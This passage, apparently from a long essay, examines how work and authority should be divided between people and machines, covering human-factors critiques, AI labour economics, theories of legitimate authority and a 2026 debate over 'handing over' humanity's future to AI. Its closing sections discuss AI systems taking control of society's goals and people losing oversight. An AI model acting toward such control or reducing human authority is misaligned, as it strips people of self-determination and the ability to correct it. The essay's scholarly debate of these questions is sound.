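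Woods proposed a different criterion, that the person and the machine together should outperform either alone. The typical machine adviser was unlikely to meet it because it left the user only two jobs, fetching data and catching bad answers, and researchers knew very little about how well people could do the second. Woods also cites a complaint from 1984 about programs for laying out computer chips. When a program finished with five wires still unconnected, the engineer was supposed to connect them. But the engineer did not know why the program had put anything where it did, and had to think through the whole problem again. A comparison of tasks would have missed this extra work, because it would have counted nearly the entire layout as the machine's.

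To avoid such designs, Woods would first find out what goes wrong in the existing work. For example, if doctors settle on a diagnosis too early, a machine that gives its own diagnosis might narrow their thinking further, while one that helps them explore other explanations could widen it. Woods still considered an automated decision system viable where the working environment is dangerous.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two properties that a machine needs to work well with people. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that users can easily redirect it when they see a need to step in.

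### Five requirements for a sound allocation

A series of papers by Georgia Tech researchers turned these criticisms into requirements that any division of work should meet, and *Measuring human-automation function allocation* supplies ways to measure how well an allocation does. The requirements are:

1. Every person and machine can perform each function assigned to them.
2. Each can perform all of their functions together under realistic conditions.
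3. The division does not create an unreasonable amount of coordination.
4. The division suits the way the work unfolds over time.
5. Designers choose the division deliberately, preferably before they build the equipment.

The comparison rule addresses only the first requirement. An airline crew may have little to do for hours and then receive a new route, which they have to program into the computer while answering the controller and looking for the right charts. They can do each of these things well, but perhaps not all at once, and if they can't, the division of work fails the second requirement.

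The fourth requirement matters because functions that look separate can affect each other physically. If an automatic throttle controls an aircraft's speed while the pilot controls its pitch, every change of speed forces the pilot to correct the pitch. In the crash at Nagoya in 1994, the first officer was pushing the nose down to continue the landing, while the autopilot was setting the thrust and the horizontal stabilizer to abandon the landing and climb. He felt strong resistance in the controls but did not know what it meant, and the autopilot did not disengage automatically.

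The researchers also warn about mismatches between authority and responsibility. They define authority as being assigned to carry out a function, and responsibility as being held to account for the result. Designers often give a machine the authority and leave a person with the responsibility. The person then has to monitor the machine, which is extra work that nobody listed as a function. In the NASA simulation, the most automated version had mismatches in the vertical flight path, the route and communication with controllers. Each required additional checks, and an overloaded pilot usually dropped monitoring before other work because the engineers had given monitoring a lower priority.

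Woods called the worst case a double bind. Someone who can only accept or reject a machine's answer may end up rejecting everything, or may never overrule it for fear of the consequences of a mistake. In practice, a nurse in that position can't use their right to overrule the software.

### How good decisions can add up to a bad one

The critics' most general point is that correct decisions about single tasks can add up to the wrong system, as in the triage desk example. Suppose a job has ten functions and automating any one of them improves performance by 1 unit. People who keep at least four functions stay practiced enough to take over if the machine fails, and this ability is worth 8 units. The table gives the result compared with having people do everything.

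| Functions automated | Gain from better task performance | Loss of the ability to take over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The machine wins all ten comparisons, but automating only six functions is best because doing the other four keeps people in practice. Any four would do this, so no particular function has to be assigned to people. The value of 8 units comes from the group of four, so it doesn't appear in any single function's score.

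A designer who measured the whole system after every step would notice the sudden drop at the seventh function. But once everything is automated, the mistake is hard to correct gradually. Handing one function back to people lowers the total from 2 to 1, a second lowers it to 0, and a third to −1. Only the fourth restores people's ability to take over and raises the total to 6. An organization that tried one change at a time would probably give up before reaching the fourth.

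The numbers are invented, but researchers have long warned of the effect. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) cites earlier work for the view that indiscriminate automation can harm a system's overall performance. It also notes that some designers prefer not to fully automate any task, so that people keep a general picture of the operation. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that allocation should move from making decisions about tasks to designing whole work systems, and should involve the people who commission and use a system as well as its engineers.

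### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the Fitts list repeat their objections that theories of teamwork do not settle what to automate and are hard to test. A team designing a control room must decide whether software or an operator will open a valve, and advice to make the two good partners does not help with that decision. The defenders also point out that the 1951 report already described safety and efficiency as goals of the whole system. It said that researchers usually cannot measure such goals directly and have to use indicators for the parts.

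In *Work-focused analysis and design*, Lintern (2012) agrees that the critics raise real issues but argues that their solutions would be counterproductive and could cripple the discipline if widely adopted. Lintern believes that a field that gave up on function allocation could not expect to work with engineers.

These replies succeed against the proposal to stop asking who does what. Even the NASA simulation, which took account of the critics' concerns, compared four ways of dividing the same functions. But the complaint about testing is weaker than it was, because designers can now count interruptions, extra monitoring and mismatches of responsibility, and check whether a division reduces them as predicted. The ten-function example also gives a definite answer about what to automate, once someone has put a value on people's ability to take over. That value is hard to estimate, and neither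 camp has an established way of doing it. In 2014, Cummings judged that the field had made little progress in balancing the roles of people and computers in the more than 60 years since it recognized the problem.

The remaining part of the critique is that analysts should compare whole arrangements of people and machines, because the value of assigning a function to either depends on who performs the others.

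### Does the critique give people a place at parity?

Nearly all the problems the critics describe arise when people and machines work together. If a hospital removed the nurses from its triage desk, no nurse would be interrupted at a bad moment or have to answer for a decision they could not check. In the NASA simulation, sharing the work made the pilot busiest, and removing the pilot would be one way to eliminate that extra work. The critique can therefore support complete automation as easily as partnership.

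Human factors researchers, including Lee and Seppelt, often write that the role of people becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful. This is plausible when the machine does the routine work and leaves emergencies to people. "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge's paper, starts from that situation. The reasoning doesn't apply to a machine at parity, which handles emergencies as well as people do.

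*The ironies of human factors* (2025) offers another possible reason to keep people. It describes human variability as an asset without which few of the usual human factors solutions would work. Someone who departs from a procedure at the right moment can rescue a badly designed system. But this is no longer a human advantage if the machine is as good at recognizing when to depart from the procedure.

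In the ten-function example, suppose people's ability to take over is worth *v* units. Automating six functions yields 6 and automating all ten yields 10 − *v*, so keeping people on the other four is better only if *v* is greater than 4. If the machine only matches people, automation gains nothing on any function, and even a small *v* is enough. But taking over from a failed machine is itself a function, and at parity a second machine could perform it just as well. A hospital could then automate all ten functions and keep the full benefit of a backup, minus the cost of the second machine. People would be the better backup only if they were cheaper, or if both machines were likely to fail in the same way.

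The critique gives designers a reason to doubt that a machine has reached parity. Trials are usually run where people are still working. Nurses straighten a sensor or repeat a question for a confused patient, and the result counts toward the machine's score. That score could fall once the nurses leave. A hospital would need to test the whole desk without nurses, including the tasks that appear only after they have gone. If the desk passed, the critics' arguments about interaction would give no further reason to bring the nurses back.

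Even without a nurse, patients would still have to describe their symptoms and understand where to go, so the machine's observability and directability would matter to them. That is a reason to design the machine well, but it doesn't create a job for a nurse.

The hospital might also decide that a named person must answer for urgency levels. *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* proposes that, besides allocating functions, designers identify the points where a person or machine makes a choice and the points where its consequences are identified. This would help the hospital give the responsible person the information and power to do the job. The reason for having such a person would come from an argument about accountability.

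Even if machines matched people on every task, most workplaces would not have to automate completely. Designers could still choose whether to keep people in the work, but the critique offers guidance only on how to include people well once that choice is made.

### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the comparison for a different reason. She criticizes the habit of calling AI "superhuman." She argues that current systems lack consciousness, feelings and any sense of their place in the world, so they can count as more than human only if being human consists of performing tasks. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver."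 She thinks the word hides what people value about being human and encourages them to devalue human agency. She agrees with Bengio that AI can be dangerous and needs better governance, but thinks he can make that case without the word.

In an interview with Nautilus, Vallor compared AI to a mirror. She said a chatbot's output reflects human intelligence without being a mind, just as a face in a bathroom mirror has no warmth or depth.

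Some reviewers dispute Vallor's account of the machines. *Shannon Vallor, The AI Mirror*, in BJPS Review of Books, argues that language models are highly intelligent because they reason cogently and produce relevant, informative text, as an intelligent person would. This challenges her comparison of AI to a mirror but not her main point, because a system could be intelligent and still feel nothing.

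A stronger reply is that human worth should not depend on what machines lack. *A blooming tree*, an essay that does not address Vallor directly, warns that any feature that distinguishes humans may stop doing so, as using language and writing college essays already have. It suggests that people can remain valuable to themselves and each other even if machines surpass them in every way. If that is right, a hospital can say that its software outperforms nurses at all six triage functions without implying anything about the nurses' worth. Vallor could accept this, since she also denies that task performance is what makes people valuable. The disagreement is over whether their value depends on a feature that only humans have.

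Neither position determines who should assign urgency levels. If people's worth doesn't depend on their tasks, they don't lose it when a machine takes over those tasks. Vallor's argument affects allocation more directly when a function seems to require a conscious being. For example, a machine could match a nurse at calming a frightened patient, but a machine without feelings cannot provide the presence of someone who cares about the patient. A designer who lists only the calming effect leaves this caring presence out of the comparison.

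## The economic case that people keep work even when machines do it better

Economists see a reason for people to keep working even when machines do the work better. A machine that spends an hour on one task cannot spend that hour on another. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a task should go to whoever gives up the least other output by doing it, even if someone else does it better. David Ricardo used the principle in the 19th century to explain why a country can gain from trading with a less productive one.

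### A worked example

Suppose a company needs data analyses and equipment repairs:

| | Analyses per hour | Repairs per hour | Analyses given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

The machine is better at both tasks, so the comparison rule would assign it both. But suppose the company has one machine hour and one human hour, and needs four repairs. If the machine makes the repairs, they take 12 minutes, and it completes 80 analyses in the remaining time. The person adds 5, for a total of 85. If the person makes the repairs, the machine completes 100 analyses, so the company gains 15 by giving the repairs to the slower worker.

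This reasoning gives the person a job but guarantees very little pay. If a machine hour costs $1, a machine repair costs 5 cents. No employer would pay a person more than that for the same repair, so the human hour is worth at most 20 cents. In general:

*highest wage = price of a machine hour × (human output per hour ÷ machine output per hour)*

The ratio comes from the task the person is relatively best at, which here is repairs, at 4/20. At that ratio, the person could earn at most 2 cents an hour if the price of a machine hour fell to 10 cents, and up to $100 if machine time were so scarce that an hour cost $500. Another copy of triage software might cost a hospital very little, but the real robots described earlier are still expensive to use.

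An hourly wage of 20 cents is less dismal than it sounds if machines have made other things cheap. It buys 20 analyses at 1 cent each, while the person could have produced only 5 in that hour. But it would not cover the rent unless housing had become cheap too.

Comparative advantage also requires the machine's lead to vary from task to task. Suppose the machine could complete 20 analyses or 16 repairs in an hour, four times the human output on both tasks. Either the machine or a person would then give up 1.25 analyses to make one repair, so comparative advantage would provide no basis for dividing the tasks between them. The same is true of a machine that exactly matches people in quality and speed. People would still have work, but only because there were too few machine hours for everything worth doing.

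Parity may even be the low point for workers' pay. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) model firms in which people and machines can ask each other for help. Asking takes time and is worthwhile only if the helper knows something the other does not, so people and machines do not team up near parity. If machines are plentiful, total labor income falls as their knowledge approaches that of people. It rises once machines know more, because people can then work on problems and consult a machine when they get stuck. But people and machines in this model take equally long on each problem, so the recovery in pay may not carry over to machines that are faster as well as more knowledgeable.

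### When wages fall below the cost of living

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, object that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and usually leaves out whether maintaining them is worth the cost. They call labor economically redundant if machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. They quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared the future of human labor to that of farm horses after the tractor. A horse might still have had a comparative advantage in some farm job, but that did not help if its feed cost more than the job was worth.

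Workers could become redundant fairly soon after machines match them. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if replacing a worker cost $1 billion and the price halved every two years, it would fall to $1,000 in about 40 years. At the same rate, a price of $1 million would fall to $1,000 in about 20 years.

People who are redundant in this sense could still work. Someone living on dividends or a public benefit could make repairs for 20 cents an hour, and comparative advantage would still favor giving them the repairs. But the wage would no longer be much reason to do the work, so they would need another, such as enjoying it.

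### Restrepo's model of an economy that machines can run

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the argument that even superintelligent machines would gain from trading with people, because the machines' time would have other uses. They suggest that a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo could be read as a formal version of this argument.

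Restrepo (2025) assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that computers with enough computing power (compute) can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control. In the paper's model, compute is limited at any moment but grows without end, and markets pay both workers and the owners of compute according to what they add to output.

The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep rising unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows.

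Any bottleneck work that only people did would hold back everything else. Its value would rise until it was worth using compute for, so machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because so many of them are available to do it at such low pay that compute is more useful elsewhere.

Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which people often take to mean that each side should do only what it is relatively best at. A large enough trading partner produces both goods and so sets their relative price. In the worked example, an owner of thousands of machines would have some of them make repairs too, so the price of a repair would stay at 5 cents and people would earn the full 20 cents an hour. If people made all the repairs, competition among them could push the price lower.

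When all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

*Y = A × (Q + H)*

Here *Q* is the compute in use, *H* is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output per unit of compute. Each person earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them at their most compute-intensive task. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than this, because otherwise a machine would do it.

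Wages therefore remain above zero but stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that total compute could one day reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then receive less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income. If machines reached parity using only today's compute, which Restrepo puts at 10²¹ operations per second, people would receive more than 99%. In this model, labor's share therefore shrinks because compute grows after parity, not because of parity itself.

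Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up worse off than they were before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much in total. Individuals can still lose heavily if their skills were scarce and machines become able to do their last remaining task. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for other limited resources, but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy.

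### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. Their model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines can do all tasks below a threshold that rises over time. On those tasks, a unit of capital (machines, buildings and so on) produces as much as a unit of labor, so comparative advantage plays no role. Wages stay high because people are scarce on the tasks that only they can do.

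This scarcity ends when machines can do more than *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks, where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor. If the two are equal, the limit is 50%. With ten times as much capital as labor, it is about 91%. Beyond the limit, there are more people than the remaining human tasks require. Some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation removes human tasks compared with how fast investment adds capital for people to work with.

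| Scenario | What machines take over | Simulated wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Keep rising |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task | Rise slightly, then collapse before AGI arrives |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

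With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, wages fall from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, a loss of nearly two-thirds. The lower figure is what people would earn in the model if machines could do nothing. This helps explain the conflict with Restrepo, who starts from an economy in which people produce everything without compute. Most workers today earn more because they use equipment and buildings that other people own. A zone without AI would have to rent these at prices that the AI economy had driven up, so its workers might earn much less than they do now.

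Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives 10% of income. With this addition, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. In another version, machines speed up research so much that wages rise again along with output. Whether wages would fall at parity in these models depends on what remains scarce.

### When the last points of accuracy cost too much

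An employer may also decide not to buy a machine as good as its workers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a series of classification decisions, such as whether an X-ray looks normal. A more accurate system leaves workers less uncertainty to resolve and so saves labor. But each gain in accuracy requires more data, more training or a larger model. The employer stops improving the system when the next gain would cost more than the labor it saves.

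Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 on reading a certain kind of scan. A system that does 80% of the work costs $20,000, and one that does all of it costs $220,000. The partial system would save the hospital $60,000 and the full system would lose it $120,000, so the hospital buys the partial one and its radiologists keep a fifth of the work. But if 50 hospitals share the cost, the full system costs each of them only $4,400 and becomes the better purchase.

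Li and colleagues found the same reversal on a much larger scale. They trained image-recognition models in 80 configurations to estimate the cost of accuracy. They also surveyed 3,778 people about the error rates of workers, and applied the results to 420 visual tasks in American jobs. The figures below are shares of the labor cost that computer vision could in principle replace:

| Who shares a system | Partial automation | Full automation | Left to people |
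|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside one firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only if each firm builds its own system. They regard sharing systems across the whole economy as an upper bound, but sharing them within narrow industry groups is enough to make it worthwhile to automate 96.7% of the labor cost, fully or partly. AI companies already sell the same general models to many customers, so the figures for shared systems are probably the better guide. The argument also has little bearing on parity, because once a machine matches people, someone has already paid for the last points of accuracy.

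### Work that buyers want a person to do

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep because customers want a human, even if a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. Pay in these jobs depends on how much customers value the human presence. The cost of a machine does not limit it, because a machine cannot supply that presence.

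Korinek and Juelfs identify three conditions for these jobs to survive. Buyers must be able to tell a person from a machine, which could be difficult if a robot priest made small mistakes to seem human. They must still want a person when the machine's record is as good or better. They also need enough income to pay for human services, and in the economy Restrepo models, that income would have to come mostly from owning compute or from public payments.

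There is some evidence against the second condition. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Participants rated the story lower when they thought an AI had written it, but they were willing to pay as much and do as much work to read the rest. Afterward, almost 40% said they would have paid less for the same story if an AI had written it, according to an article in Stuff (2025). People's stated preference for human work may therefore be a poor predictor of what they will pay for it.

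One short story is a narrow test, and readers never meet the author. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* points out that buyers have long paid more for handmade goods. The preference could be stronger for live performance or care, where the person is present. Restrepo expects some of this work to stay human, but doubts that the preference would survive a large difference in quality. Few parents, for instance, would refuse a far better machine doctor for their sick child because it lacked "the human touch."

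Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that machines will never match humans at work that depends on first-hand experience, such as a teacher noticing that a student has shut down, because no training data contains that experience. In Wong's account, spending shifts toward this work as AI makes other things cheaper, and pay for it rises. Wong's opening example is IKEA, which retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote design consultants after a chatbot took over about 47% of customer inquiries. This shows that new human work can appear, but not that a machine could never do it. A machine might also learn from recorded results which responses help a student, without having had the experience itself.

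A preference for human workers might still support too few jobs. A government could reserve more work for humans, and Korinek and Suh simulate one that slows automation to maximize wage growth. In their 20-year scenario, it intervenes from around year 14. Wages then keep rising instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output it could have had.

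### Work without control

None of these arguments is a reason for people to keep authority. In the worked example, the person makes repairs because the machine's time is more valuable elsewhere, but the company's owner could still let the machine decide what needs repairing. At a triage desk, the software might outperform the nurse most at diagnosis and least at getting a blood pressure cuff onto a frightened child. Comparative advantage would then assign diagnosis to the software and leave the nurse to put on the cuff.

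Judges and lawmakers are a partial exception, because their work consists of exercising authority. But if they keep that work only because the public prefers humans in these roles, they could lose it when that preference changes. Korinek and Juelfs think insisting on human work when machines do it better might come to seem "brutish."

Having a job would also give people less bargaining power than it does now. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed." A strike would then put little pressure on anyone, so people who wanted a say in how machines were used would need another source of influence.

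## The case for human authority over purposes and final decisions

People who have lost their bargaining power as workers might still claim authority over machines by arguing that machines exist to serve people. This argument is about who decides what a system is for, and performing every function better would not give a machine a say in that decision. Engineers applied the argument to nuclear plants in 1983. Political philosophers have debated for much longer whether knowing better gives anyone a right to rule.

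### The human role in the 1983 nuclear method

Pulliam and colleagues, whose decision matrix compares human and machine performance, argued that some minimum human role will always be necessary, however good automatic control becomes, because machines exist to do people's work and someone has to control them for that purpose. They illustrated this minimum with an imaginary power plant that runs and refuels without supervision. The plant has only three states (in place, running and closed), and people act only twice, to start it and to close it.

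A real plant has many more states, such as testing, maintenance and partial failure. Designers therefore have to ask which changes of state people must be able to control in order to meet their economic, social and regulatory objectives. They also agree on a general role for people before allocating any functions.

Pulliam and colleagues warn against treating the operator and the automatic controller as equivalent, even when both can do the job. People must keep ultimate control of what they build, and they must know what is happening whenever the machine takes over. To show what this requires, the method compares three arrangements:

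- **Symmetrical control.** The operator and the controller both read the plant's sensors and both send it commands. Neither knows what the other is planning, so their commands can conflict.
- **Allocated control.** A fixed rule divides the tasks. For instance, the operator positions the control rods while the controller regulates the water supply. This removes the conflict, but the operator also needs a way to change the level of production, shut the plant down, or step in when the controller or the rule itself fails.
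- **Hierarchical control.** The controller runs all or part of the plant inside an outer loop that belongs to the operator, who can watch it, override it, run the plant directly and decide which functions it takes on.

Pulliam and colleagues favor the hierarchical arrangement and draw six rules from the comparison:

1. People keep ultimate control, in that they set the objectives and can start or stop the process.
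2. People can override the controller to correct it.
3. People receive information about what the controller is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
4. The controller receives notice when a person acts, so that it can plan for what the person intends.
5. The displays suit the way people actually behave.
6. Operators get enough support to have an adequate mental model of the plant if they have to take over.

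Parity weakens some of these rules more than others. Overriding a faulty controller and taking over from it are backup work, which a second machine could do equally well. But the rule that people set the objectives survives, because the plant belongs to its owners even if a machine could choose objectives as wisely as they do. The owners need information about the plant to use that authority, so the rule about informing people survives too.

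But the purpose of a machine doesn't show that people must be able to interrupt it. Pulliam and colleagues accept this for engineered safety features such as emergency cooling, which operators may be able to observe but not fully control. There is good reason for such limits. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the reactor's state and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. Pulliam and colleagues describe such a feature as an allocation to people "at the design, policy, or regulatory level." Designers and regulators decide in advance what should happen and deliberately leave the operator out of the immediate response.

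People can therefore keep ultimate control by controlling policy, even if they cannot intervene in particular cases. If a hospital barred nurses from lowering the urgency level its software assigns to a suspected heart attack, people would still be in charge of triage as long as they could change the rule.

The exception also shows how little people might be left to decide. A hospital that tells its software to "do what is best for patients" has set an objective, but the software still has to weigh one patient's pain against another's risk of dying, which is also a choice about purposes. A more general objective leaves more of these choices to whoever interprets it.

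### Expertise and the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), examines the old argument that the wise should rule. It has three steps: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which those are, and those people should therefore have power over everyone else. Estlund is willing to grant the first two steps but rejects the last, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't give the doctor a right to command it.

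On Estlund's view, political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who is wise, so a claim to superior wisdom doesn't meet this requirement. Democracy can meet it, partly because its procedures don't rank citizens by wisdom, and partly because they tend to produce better decisions than chance.

Suppose a city has $500 million a year to spend, and a machine is better than the council at every part of drawing up the budget. Its forecasts of tax revenue are easy to check a year later, so residents of all political views could accept that it forecasts well. It is harder to check whether another $10 million should go to bus service or lower taxes. Bus riders and drivers might judge the same result differently, and they might disagree about who should judge it. On Estlund's view, the machine could give excellent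 advice on this question without having any right to settle it.

This argument rules out expertise as a source of authority, but it does not require people to keep all authority themselves. Residents could vote to let the machine set the budget, and its power would then come from their vote. If the next council could cancel the arrangement by a simple majority, the residents would still be in charge. A permanent arrangement would be much harder to justify, because it would bind future residents who never agreed to it.

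Joseph Raz gives superior performance more weight. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authority exists to serve the people subject to it. Someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. Such a directive replaces your own weighing of those reasons rather than counting as one more reason among them.

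An example shows why Raz insists on replacement. Suppose the budget involves 100 choices between two options. The council would pick the better option in 70 and the machine in 85, and their errors are independent. They would disagree about 36 choices on average, and the machine would be right in 25.5 of those. If the council overruled the machine in a random half of the disagreements, it would get 77.5 choices right on average, which is more than the 70 it would get alone but fewer than the 85 it would get by always following the machine.

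Raz's test therefore favors a machine that is better than the council but not one that merely matches it, since residents would do no better by following an equally good machine. Such a machine could still have some authority if the city needed a single decision that everyone would stick to, but the council could provide that too.

Raz also recognizes matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious case. Setting a city's priorities may be another, partly because a budget expresses what kind of place the residents want to live in. In later work, Raz adds that people must be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions. A machine whose superiority nobody could verify would fail that requirement.

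The two theories lead to the following division of the budget:

| Part of the budget | Estlund | Raz |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tax revenue | The council may rely on the machine, but keeps the power to stop | Follow the machine if it is more accurate |
| Choosing the order of road repairs | The council may delegate this, subject to recall | Follow the machine if it serves residents' reasons better |
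| Trading bus service against lower taxes | Residents or their representatives decide | Follow the machine, unless deciding together matters more than deciding well |

They differ most over the trade-off in the last row. If residents' existing reasons already determine the best balance between buses and taxes, a good enough machine can find it. But people often work out what they want by arguing about it. A resident who has never thought about the buses may change her mind after hearing from a neighbor who depends on them. Until residents have had that argument, their reasons are incomplete, and the machine cannot have the argument for them. This is a reason to leave broad priorities to people even on Raz's theory, but it does not apply to the forecasts or the road repairs.

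### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies and their critics publicly discussed the same question, focusing mostly on "handover," in which humanity deliberately gives AI control over humanity's future. The essayist Scott Alexander had defended the idea a few weeks earlier in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from "successionism," the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think that AI systems in control might serve those interests best.

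Alexander describes several versions and seems to prefer the one he calls "God." It begins with an AI of godlike ability that people have satisfied themselves is fully aligned, meaning that it wants what is good for them. He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity."

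Axios described a similar line of thought at Anthropic on November 25. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in a February interview that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI.

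This argument combines Raz's with the moral case against keeping a worse performer. It is strong where people agree on the goal and can count the deaths. But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, while an AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would choose the destination too. Evidence that machines drive safely is therefore not evidence that they should choose society's goals.

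Some people accept handover because they expect every alternative to be worse. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He told her that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that after superintelligence "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go." His greatest fear was that everyone would die. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but finds the proposed alternatives either worse or too unstable to last, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all.

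Nobody has good figures on how many people hold these views. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote, so her estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey. Mills cites unnamed sources for the claim that some Anthropic employees agree humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that this was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles," but that not everyone who held it thought it was good. He had criticized what he called the "silent consensus" a week earlier in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture.

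Amodei replied to Axios on the day its report appeared. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he calls it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that society must not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. He opposed letting AI govern society but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he also compared rule by AI to autocracy, arguing that even if an autocrat made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

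That comparison makes the same point as Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Amodei had made a similar point before, saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people decided worse. Other remarks are harder to fit into his distinction between governing and carrying out tasks. Distributing a society's resources is closer to governing than to a task like driving a car, yet in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems do this according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

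Williams doubts Amodei's denial, citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, while Mowshowitz finds it consistent with his public record. An old Anthropic slide that emerged in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box," but Mowshowitz doubts that the slide had full company approval. Either way, the distinction is useful for allocation because it limits AI's authority rather than the work AI can do.

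Leaders of rival companies also rejected handover. On November 22, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch." At a conference the same month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea."

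These statements are closer to Amodei's than they sound. All three men say people should stay in charge of society while running companies or divisions that automate more and more work. Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products." His own company, Anthropic, is open to similar criticism. He wrote that it would probably not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say how much autonomy it should have. Meanwhile, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next.

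OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with his colleague Greg Brockman. It gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two want AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would postpone the allocation problem by keeping machines from getting too far ahead of people.

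Beyond the question of who should make decisions, Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover and when most of humanity would have agreed to one. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another, so even the happy version looks to her more like a dystopia. Alexander could reply that people would be better off under a truly benevolent ruler than they are now. But his proposal starts with someone asking the machine to arrange the world, and that person has no more right than the machine to decide for everyone else. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that the machine is benevolent, which is a separate reason for caution.

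Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* on December 1 that the world was approaching a point at which key decisions could pass from people to machines. "Point" may be misleading, since people could also lose control without ever deciding to give it up.

### How formal authority can become empty

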